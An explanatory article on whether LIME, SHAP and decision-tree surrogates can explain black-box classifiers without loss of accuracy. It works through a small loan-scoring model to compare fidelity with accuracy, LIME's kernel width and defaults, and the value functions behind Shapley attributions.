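# SHAP, LIME and decision-tree surrogates: can black-box classifiers be explained without loss of accuracy?

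## What is a black-box classifier, and what could explaining it without loss of accuracy mean?

A black-box classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into classes by a procedure people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. LIME, SHAP and decision-tree surrogates are three ways to explain such a model. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. SHAP divides a single prediction among the model's inputs using a rule from game theory. A decision-tree surrogate imitates the whole model with a short series of yes/no questions. People who recommend such methods often say they make a black box interpretable without loss of accuracy. That phrase has at least three meanings, and the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

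A classifier takes in the features of a case, such as an applicant's income or age, and returns a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". Developers usually use a learning algorithm to find the rule that connects the two, rather than writing it by hand. The algorithm searches for a function that fits past cases with known outcomes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines accuracy as the extent to which that function correctly predicts unseen cases, so developers measure it on a test set kept out of training.

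Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability of one class. Somebody must then set a threshold to turn that score into a decision. A lender who fears defaults can raise the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the model. A good explanation of why an applicant's score is so far above the average can therefore be a poor explanation of why the lender approved the loan, and vice versa.

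### A small loan model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (x1), no missed payments (x2) and home ownership (x3). The score is the predicted probability that the applicant will repay:

f = 0.10 + 0.30 x1 + 0.10 x2 + 0.40 x1 x2

The lender approves an applicant when the classifier's output is 0.5 or more. The four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common among applicants, and x3 always equals x1, so everyone with a steady income owns a home and nobody else does.

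| Steady income (x1) | No missed payments (x2) | Home owner (x3) | Output f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | refuse |

The applicant who wants an explanation is in the top row, (1,1,1), with a score of 0.90. The average score in the population is 0.40.

This formula is harder to explain than it looks, for two reasons. The first is its last term, an interaction that adds 0.40 only when x1 and x2 are both 1. A steady income therefore adds 0.30 for someone who has missed payments and 0.70 for someone who has not. Any method that gives income a single number has to combine those two values, and different methods combine them differently.

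The other difficulty is that nobody could discover from the records of real applicants that the formula does not use home ownership. Replacing x1 (steady income) with x3 (home ownership) throughout the formula leaves every row of the table the same. To tell the two formulas apart, one has to submit an invented applicant with a steady income, no missed payments and no home. The lender's formula gives this applicant 0.90, and the altered formula gives 0.20.

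Anyone who can see the formula doesn't need LIME or SHAP. But the example is useful because we can apply a method to the model's outputs alone, as if the formula were hidden, and then check the result against what the model computes.

### Black boxes and ways of explaining them

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary. A random forest is too complicated because it combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. A person could read any one of them, but nobody can hold them all in mind. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again, is proprietary and is computed from more than 130 inputs. By this definition, even a model as simple as the loan model would be a black box if the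 lender refused to publish it.

There are reasons to look inside a classifier even when it scores well on a test set. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a whale-detection model that had learned to use artefacts in the audio files instead of the sounds. This flaw did not lower its performance on the test set, presumably because the test files had the same artefacts. In lending, an applicant rejected because of a credit score would want to know how it was determined. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which the scores of three US credit bureaus differed by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers.

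Developers can meet the demand in two broad ways. They can train an inherently interpretable model by restricting the learning algorithm to models that people can read, such as short decision trees, short lists of rules or linear formulas with few terms. Or they can train whichever model predicts best and then apply a separate procedure to explain it, leaving the model unchanged. This second approach is called post-hoc explanation and includes LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees.

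The line between black-box and interpretable models is less sharp than the terms suggest. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's book, points out that a boosted ensemble of trees, normally a black box, becomes roughly a sum of one-feature curves if each tree is limited to one split. A decision tree with a thousand leaves, though nominally interpretable, is too large for a person to follow.

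Post-hoc methods also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction. For the applicant at (1,1,1), it might show how much income and payment history each contributed to raising the score from 0.40 to 0.90. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, as the table above does. LIME and SHAP are local methods that return attributions, numbers for each feature's share in one prediction. A surrogate tree is global. In their general form, all three are model-agnostic, meaning they need no access to a model's internals. They submit inputs, many of them altered copies of real ones, and record the model's outputs.

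This approach is older than its current names. In the late 1980s Stephen Gallant published a routine for extracting if-then rules from a simple neural network, which Zhou (2004) regards as the origin of the field in *Rule Extraction*. By the mid-1990s there was enough such work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review it in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. At about the same time, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

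Interest in explaining arbitrary models surged around 2015. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP. It showed that LIME and five other existing methods produce explanations of the same additive form, and used game theory to single out one member of that family. Some of the six already used the same game theory, so SHAP partly consolidated existing work. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted post-hoc techniques.

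### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model trained on the black box's outputs rather than on the true outcomes. Its accuracy is how well its predictions match the true outcomes, and its fidelity is how well they match the black box's predictions. Both are calculated the same way, which is perhaps why people confuse them.

Suppose a black box sorts 100 cases into two classes and gets 90 right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90 of the 100. The surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on where the ten disagreements fall. With only two classes, the surrogate is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer and wrong whenever it disagrees with a right one. It therefore gets all 100 cases right if the disagreements fall on the black box's ten errors, but only 80 if they all fall on its correct answers.

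If all ten disagreements fall on cases that the black box got right, the surrogate keeps 80 of the 90 correct answers and repeats all ten errors, so its accuracy is 80%. If all ten fall on the black box's errors, the surrogate keeps the 90 correct answers and corrects the ten errors, so its accuracy is 100%. In general, when k of the disagreements fall on errors, the surrogate is right on (90 − (10 − k)) + k = 80 + 2k cases.

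| Disagreements that fall on the black box's errors (k) | Correct answers kept | Errors put right | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 100% |

If the disagreements were unrelated to the errors, we would expect k to be about 1 and the accuracy about 82%. More generally, for a two-class black box with accuracy A and a surrogate with fidelity F, the surrogate's accuracy lies between |A + F − 1| and 1 − |A − F|.

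Craven and Shavlik extracted a decision tree from a neural network that recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, with 90.6% accuracy. The tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of test cases and was 87.6% accurate, so it predicted the true labels better than it predicted the network's outputs. These figures imply that where the two disagreed, the network was right about three times in five.

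Zhou argued that whenever the black box makes an error, a surrogate must either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. A surrogate with 100% fidelity makes all the same errors, so its accuracy equals the black box's. Zhou thought that researchers had been pursuing two different goals without noticing. Someone who wants an accurate and readable system should not care about fidelity, while someone who wants to understand a particular network should not care about the surrogate's accuracy. In the second case, it is even a bad sign if the surrogate is more accurate than the network, because its rules then cannot be the ones the network follows.

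Fidelity is also limited because it compares only outputs, not how each model arrives at them. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compare twelve ways to approximate a random forest and warn that a surrogate can closely reproduce the forest's predictions while relying on different variables.

A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it covers. In the loan model, the rule "approve home owners who have missed no payments" matches the lender's decision for every real applicant, so its fidelity on the population is 100%, even though it names a feature that the model does not use. Over all eight combinations of the three features, the rule disagrees with the model on two, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), so its fidelity falls to 75%.

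### Three readings of "without loss of accuracy"

The US military research agency DARPA gave the ambition an influential form. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* programme set out to produce "more explainable models, while maintaining a high level of learning performance". There are three quite different ways in which somebody might claim to have managed it:

- (a) The black box stays in use, and a separate procedure explains it.
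- (b) A surrogate replaces the black box.
- (c) An interpretable model, trained directly on the data, does as well as the black box.

Explaining a black box that stays in use doesn't change its accuracy, because the model itself is unchanged. The applicant at (1,1,1) scores 0.90 with or without an explanation. *Improving Explanations* (2026) uses this reading when it lists SHAP and LIME among methods that leave classification accuracy unchanged, though it cautions that some such methods may be less faithful to the system. The claim is true, but it doesn't show that an explanation is any good, since picking features at random would preserve accuracy just as well. This reading leaves open fidelity, or whether the explanation fits the model.

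Some mismatch between an explanation and the model it explains is almost unavoidable. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is a complete description of the model. Rudin objects that if an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time and nobody can tell which tenth, we cannot trust any of it.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on a readable model whose exact feature importances were known. The ranking from a sampling version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking after 25 samples and 0.87 after 500, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME's correlation levelled off at about 0.63 as the number of samples grew. Part of this shortfall may be because LIME's scores and the model's exact importances measure different things, but a user who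 took LIME's ranking for the model's own would still have been misled.

Replacing the black box with a surrogate can reduce accuracy, because the surrogate now makes the decisions. The range from 80% to 100% applies here, so a high fidelity score does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved. The exception is a surrogate that provably gives the same output as the black box on every input in the domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this functional equivalence from fidelity measured on a sample, and notes that the difficulty of achieving it depends strongly on the kinds of model involved. Attributions cannot replace the black box. Mairhöfer and colleagues observe that SHAP values describe aspects of a model without providing an interpretable model that predicts. LIME does fit a simple model, but it holds only in the neighbourhood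 of one case.

An interpretable model trained directly on the data raises no question of fidelity, because there is no black box for it to match. Whether it is less accurate than a black box has to be tested on each dataset. Lundberg and Lee start from a tension between accuracy and interpretability, whereas Rudin calls it a myth that one must be traded for the other.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured something close to all three on the same 13 real datasets. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, and attaching an explanation would not have changed that score. An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, reached 0.900 when trained directly on the outcomes.

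They also rebuilt a predictor from SHAP attributions alone, as a test of the attributions and not for practical use. It reached 0.895 but reproduced only about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' scores, so its loss of fidelity was much more visible than its loss of predictive performance.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which no additive model can represent, so other readable models could do better. The 0.40 x1 x2 term in the loan formula is an interaction, and a decision tree that splits on income and then on missed payments represents it exactly.

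## How does LIME explain one prediction?

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on the idea that a classifier too complicated to follow as a whole may still behave simply near one case. To explain a loan applicant's score of 0.90, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant and runs the black box on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

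### The algorithm

LIME first describes the case in terms a person can read, which may differ from the terms the model uses. A text classifier, for example, may turn each word into a long, unreadable list of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe a document by its words, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that LIME has removed. In a photograph, each 1 or 0 shows whether LIME has kept or greyed out a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table, LIME sorts the values of each numerical column into bins, and a 1 means that the value is in the same bin as in the original case. A reader can then learn that an income between 30,000 and 45,000 raised the score, rather than only that income did. The original case is a row of ones for all three types of data.

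Next, LIME makes perturbed rows by switching some of the ones to zeros at random. It turns each perturbed row back into an input the model accepts, such as the document with the corresponding words deleted, and records the model's output. If there are more than two classes, LIME explains each class's probability separately.

Each perturbation then gets a weight that depends on its distance from the original. The formula for the weight is an exponential kernel:

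π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case to explain, z is a perturbation and D(x, z) is the distance between them. An unaltered copy of x has distance 0 and weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The kernel width σ controls how fast the weight falls, and therefore how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers.

The last step is to fit the linear formula. A document may contain hundreds of different words, too many for a reader to interpret a coefficient for each, so the user sets a maximum number of features, K. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. LIME starts with a penalty heavy enough to make every coefficient zero, then lowers it until K features have nonzero coefficients. Because the penalty also shrinks these coefficients, LIME then refits the K features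 by weighted least squares without it.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

- f is the black box.
- G is a family of readable models, such as linear formulas, and g is one member of it.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x.
- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, which measures how hard g is to read.
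- ξ(x) is the explanation, the g for which the sum of the two is smallest.

For linear formulas, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the perturbations:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The black box receives the perturbation z in its own format, while g receives z′, the matching row of ones and zeros. Ω(g) is 0 if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite if it has more, which rules out longer formulas. Solving this problem exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates the solution with Lasso. The same objective also works for other readable models. For example, G could be the family of decision trees, with Ω(g) as the depth of the tree.

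Each coefficient predicts how much the output would change if LIME switched that feature off. The repository for LIME's software package gives the example of a random forest that classifies newsgroup posts as being about atheism or Christianity. The forest is right on 92.4% of test posts. It gave one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME's coefficients for the words "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words brought the probability close to the predicted 0.31 (0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12). The forest had classified the post correctly, but partly because of words in the email header that are unrelated to religion.

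### The width of the neighbourhood

The loan model shows how much LIME's explanation depends on σ. If we ignore home ownership, the applicant with a steady income and no missed payments has two features that can each be kept or switched off (set to 0). This gives four possible perturbations, including the unaltered copy. Suppose LIME produces all four equally often and the squared distance D² is the number of features switched off. At σ = 1, the weight is then exp(−D²). *gaussian_kernel*, a help page for the R package localModel, describes this as the kernel from the original LIME article.

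| Steady income (x1) | No missed payments (x2) | Model's output | Weight, very wide kernel | Weight, σ = 1 | LIME's formula, very wide kernel | LIME's formula, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Switching off one feature multiplies a perturbation's weight by the same factor whether or not the other feature is on. The least-squares slope for steady income is therefore the weighted average output with steady income minus the weighted average output without it. Let p be the weighted share of perturbations in which the other feature, no missed payments, stays on.

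- With steady income, the average is 0.90p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.50p.
- Without it, the average is 0.20p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.10p.
- The slope is the difference, 0.30 + 0.40p.

The same steps give the feature "no missed payments" a slope of 0.10 + 0.40p. Each slope is the feature's own effect plus a share of the 0.40 interaction. That share depends on how often the other feature is present among the weighted perturbations.

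A very wide kernel gives all four perturbations the same weight, so p = 0.50. At σ = 1, p is (1 + 0.37) / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 0.14), or about 0.73. As the kernel narrows further, the unaltered copy gets nearly all the weight and p approaches 1. The fitted formula underestimates the applicant's true score by 0.40(1 − p)².

| Kernel | p | Slope for steady income | Slope for no missed payments | Shortfall from the true 0.90 |
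|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| σ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Very narrow | approaches 1 | approaches 0.70 | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0 |

All of these answers are valid, but they measure different effects. The narrow kernel gives the effect for this applicant alone, whose score would fall by 0.70, from 0.90 to 0.20, if they lost their steady income. The wide kernel gives the average effect of a steady income over people with and without missed payments. But the user chooses the width, and an applicant who receives only the figure 0.59 cannot tell which effect it measures. In this example, the width never changes the order of the two features, because the interaction adds the same amount to both slopes, but it can change the order when there are three or more features.

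The user also chooses which output to explain. The lender approves only applicants with both features, so the decision, coded as 1 or 0, is x1 × x2. When LIME fits the decision, both features have a slope of p and appear equally important. When LIME fits the score, steady income appears clearly more important.

### What the lime package does by default

Few users choose a width themselves, so the defaults matter. The LIME package's documentation lists the following:

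| Data | Kernel width | Perturbations | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 5,000 | Euclidean |
| Text | 25 | 5,000 | cosine |
| Images | 0.25 | 1,000 | cosine |

The package sorts numerical columns into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. By default, if the user wants six features or fewer, it chooses them by adding them to the formula one at a time. Otherwise it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. These methods have replaced Lasso as the default. The final fit uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients.

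LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data is very large. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse the package's own kernel, which divides the squared distance by twice the squared width. With d columns and the documented width, a perturbation that differs from the original in every column gets a weight of exp(−d / 1.125d), or about 0.41, however many columns there are. An exact copy gets a weight of 1. For the two-feature loan example, the default width gives slopes of about 0.54 and 0.34, which are closer to those from the very wide kernel than to those from the narrow one.

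Setting a small width also lets the ridge penalty shrink the slopes too much. With 5,000 perturbations of the loan applicant, about 1,250 have only steady income switched off. At a package width of 0.25, each of them has a weight of e⁻⁸, so their total weight is 0.42, while the ridge penalty has a default strength of 1. The package would report slopes of about 0.21 and 0.15 instead of the 0.70 and 0.50 that a narrow kernel should give.

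Sampling noise also gets worse. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that LIME's coefficients settle within a chosen margin of error given enough perturbations, but the number in their guarantee grows in proportion to e^(4/σ²). That factor is 55 at σ = 1 and almost nine million at σ = 0.5. Fewer perturbations may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not necessarily the smallest.

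### What the coefficients measure

The loan calculation was easy because there were only four possible inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME on numerical tables in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). They studied a slightly simplified version in which the black box is a linear formula, so anyone can check the explanation against it. LIME's coefficients were proportional to the model's true slopes, and features the model did not use got a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

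However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one experiment, the black box was 10x1 − 10x2 and ignored eight other features. The two slopes were equal in size, but LIME's coefficients for x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient for x2 disappeared, although the model depended on x2 as much as before.

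Because LIME bins features, an unlucky kernel width can hide an important one. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient is the true slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside. If the weighted perturbations happen to centre on the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. Changing the kernel width shifts that centre.

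In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg extended the analysis to the package's default method and to any black box with bounded outputs. As the number of perturbations grows, the coefficients settle on values that one can calculate exactly. For a very wide kernel and m bins per column, the coefficient of a feature is

m/(m − 1) × (average output when the feature stays in its bin − average output overall)

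A yes/no feature has two bins. Applicants with a steady income average 0.65 and the overall average is 0.40, so the formula gives 2 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.50, the same slope as before.

The analysis also covers home ownership, which the loan formula ignores, although data on real applicants could not rule it out as a factor. The package draws each column independently, even when the columns are strongly correlated in the training data. It therefore creates applicants with a steady income and no home. The model's outputs for them show that home ownership makes no difference, so its coefficient is zero apart from noise. The drawback is that an explanation of one applicant's prediction depends partly on the model's outputs for invented applicants.

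Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's coefficients depend only on which bins a case falls into. Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, even if the black box gives them very different scores. An applicant who earns slightly more than another may fall in a different bin and get a completely different explanation. They also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts when the black box is a decision tree on numerical data, because the tree's splits need not line up with LIME's bins.

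Similar analyses exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives LIME's exact coefficients for text and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that for smooth image models, a superpixel's coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients measure a pixel's importance by adding up the model's sensitivity to that pixel as the image changes gradually from a blank to the original. These results are reassuring for simple models, but people typically use LIME to explain complex ones.

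### When a linear formula does not fit

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits from the outset. First, the chosen representation may be unable to express what the model does. In their example, a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of superpixels to keep or grey out can explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture. Second, the model may be so non-linear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear formula is faithful to it.

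They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the perturbations and showing the result to the user. The package reports R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the formula reproduces, along with the formula's prediction for the original case. In the loan example with a very wide kernel, R² is high, at 0.89. But for an applicant with a steady income and missed payments, the formula gives 0.50, enough for approval, while the lender's model gives 0.40, which means refusal.

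Many later variants of LIME try to improve the fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces the linear formula with a small tree. The method first fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted perturbations, then converts it into a neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. The conversion turns each hard yes/no split into a gradual one, so an input just above a threshold gets nearly the same treatment as one just below it. Further training then adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely.

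They tested the method on eight datasets, each time explaining a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² on perturbations around each case. It includes their results for GLIME, which Tan and colleagues proposed. GLIME also uses a linear formula but draws nearby perturbations more often, while LIME draws them from everywhere and gives the distant ones less weight.

| Dataset | LIME (linear) | GLIME (linear, local sampling) | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
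|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat standard LIME on seven of the eight datasets, often by a wide margin. The linear formula was better on Ames Housing, which has 80 features. The averages over all eight datasets are 0.51 for LIME, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree, so better sampling alone accounted for over half of the improvement.

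Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also varied the depth of the network they were explaining. With three or more hidden layers, the linear formula's R² often dropped below 0.2 and sometimes approached zero. The fit of ordinary trees levelled off or declined from two or three layers on, while the neural trees held up much better. They conclude that linear models are "fundamentally incapable" of approximating deep networks, even locally. Their main results don't support so strong a claim, because the network there had four hidden layers and the linear formula still reached an R² of 0.87 on Ames Housing and 0.89 on Diabetes. Depth seems to make a poor linear fit more likely, but the data also matter a great deal.

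The neural tree fits better, but its explanations varied more between repeated runs, most of all on Digits. It is also harder to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a user can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but a gradual split sends each input partly down both branches, so the rules along any one path only approximate what the surrogate computes.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes both the formula and the sampling. Its surrogate, HF-LIME, is built from hinges, which are terms that stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise or fall in a straight line. A hinge can show that extra income helps only above a certain level, and products of hinges can show interactions. To generate perturbations, they pick a random direction from the case and then a random distance, with short distances more likely when the kernel is narrow. All the perturbations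 therefore come from the neighbourhood the user asked for.

The tests compared HF-LIME with standard LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that uses HF-LIME's sampling but keeps the linear formula. They covered five datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. Error was measured as the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the surrogate's output and the black box's probability on 50,000 fresh points around each case. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's and HF-LIME's was 65% lower, so most of the gain again came from the sampling.

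Some of LIME's errors in this comparison are suspiciously large. At the default width, its error for a neural network on the breast cancer data was 0.985. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, because the true outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1. One likely reason is that LIME fitted its formula to perturbations from the whole feature space, whereas the test points came from a ball around the case. The figure therefore shows how badly the formula can do in a region it was not fitted to, and probably overstates LIME's error on its own perturbations. Shrestha and colleagues also note that the default width exceeds 1 for any table with two or more columns, and they do not consider it truly local.

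For the loan model, a decision tree that splits on income and then on missed payments would remove the problem at any kernel width. It is more accurate than a single coefficient of 0.59 and still easy to follow. With thirty features and several interactions, the tree would be much harder to read, which is why LIME penalizes complexity.

### From one explanation to several

Even a perfect local explanation covers only one case, so Ribeiro and colleagues added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small set of explanations to represent the whole model. It first runs LIME on many cases and records the absolute value of each coefficient in a grid, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total, so features that matter in many cases score highly. The procedure then picks cases one at a time, choosing the one whose explanation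 adds the greatest total importance from features not yet covered. It skips a case with the same explanation as an earlier pick, because that case adds nothing. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this step-by-step choice always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. By default, the package explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and shows the user five.

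## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the gap between one prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction, and divides it among the features so that their shares add up to exactly that gap. The loan applicant scored 0.90 and the average score is 0.40, so there is 0.50 to divide. The user doesn't have to set a kernel width, as in LIME, but must still choose how to estimate the model's output when only some of the features are known. That choice can change an explanation as much as the kernel width does.

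### Sharing a joint payoff

Suppose several people run a business together, and some of them contribute more when the others are there. Paying each person only what they could earn alone leaves some of the profit undistributed, while paying each what the business would lose if they left may require more than the total profit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in *A value for n-person games* (1953), where he set down three simple axioms that only one rule satisfies. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

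The members arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for how much the total rises when they arrive. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature "arrives" when its value becomes known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed this approach in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for computing Shapley values. But *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists a 2009 version that retrained the model on every possible subset of the features. SHAP avoids the retraining by estimating what the existing model would output with some features missing.

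In symbols, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of features.
- S is a coalition, a set of known features that does not include i. The sum runs over all such coalitions, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of features in S.
- v(S) is the value function, the output we take the model to give when only the features in S are known.

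The first bracket is the weight given to coalition S, equal to the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i joins S. Three features can be ordered in six ways. A given feature comes first in two of them, second in two (once after each of the others) and last in two, so the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

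The simplest value function compares the applicant with a single reference case. Here the reference is (0,0,0), an applicant with no steady income, some missed payments and no home, who scores 0.10. Known features keep our applicant's values, and missing ones take the reference's. If steady income is added before payment history, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. If it is added afterwards, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so steady income gets the average, 0.50. Payment history adds 0.10 if it comes before steady income and 0.50 if it comes after, so it gets 0.30. Home ownership never changes the output and gets 0. The three attributions add up to 0.80, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.90 and the reference's 0.10.

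SHAP's rule splits the interaction term of 0.40 equally between the two features that produce it. LIME with a very wide kernel gave the same two slopes, but its formula fell short of this applicant's score because LIME also fits the intercept. SHAP fixes the intercept at the baseline of 0.10, so its total equals the score of 0.90 exactly. The two methods would generally give different numbers if three or more features interacted jointly.

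### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by three properties that they think any additive explanation should have:

- **Efficiency**, which they call local accuracy: the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness**: a feature that is absent from the input, such as a word that does not occur in the document, gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

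Lundberg and Lee state that only one additive explanation satisfies efficiency, missingness and consistency, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. If so, any additive method that gives different attributions, including LIME with its usual kernel, must violate efficiency or consistency.

The theorem relies heavily on *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985), which proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and monotonic. Lundberg and Lee call monotonicity "consistency". Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. Lundberg and Lee argue that symmetry is redundant in their setting and leave it out.

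Sundararajan and Najmi show with a counterexample that this step is a mistake. Their rule always reveals the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders, and credits each feature with the change it makes. It has all three listed properties, but its attributions are not Shapley values. In the loan model, revealing income first and payment history second gives them 0.30 and 0.50 against the reference (0,0,0), which reverses their ranking. When the output is the lender's decision, x1 × x2, the same rule gives payment history all the credit and income none, although the two features have identical roles in the product. Adding symmetry to the list of properties makes the theorem correct, and few people would object to requiring it.

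A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes as given the value function, which specifies what every coalition of features is worth. We have to choose how to define that worth, because a model normally needs a value for every feature and has no output for an applicant whose income is unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, since the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing the payoff for a given set of coalition values. But it cannot justify one SHAP explanation over another that uses a different value function.

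### Three explanations of one applicant

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish three standard value functions. The single-reference version fills in missing features from one chosen case, as above. The marginal version fills them in from many background cases, regardless of the known features' values, and averages the outputs. The conditional version also averages, but only over cases that match the known features.

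The following table shows the value of every coalition for the applicant at (1,1,1). The marginal and conditional versions use the whole population of applicants as the background.

| Known features | Single reference (0,0,0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Payments | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Home | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Income, payments | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
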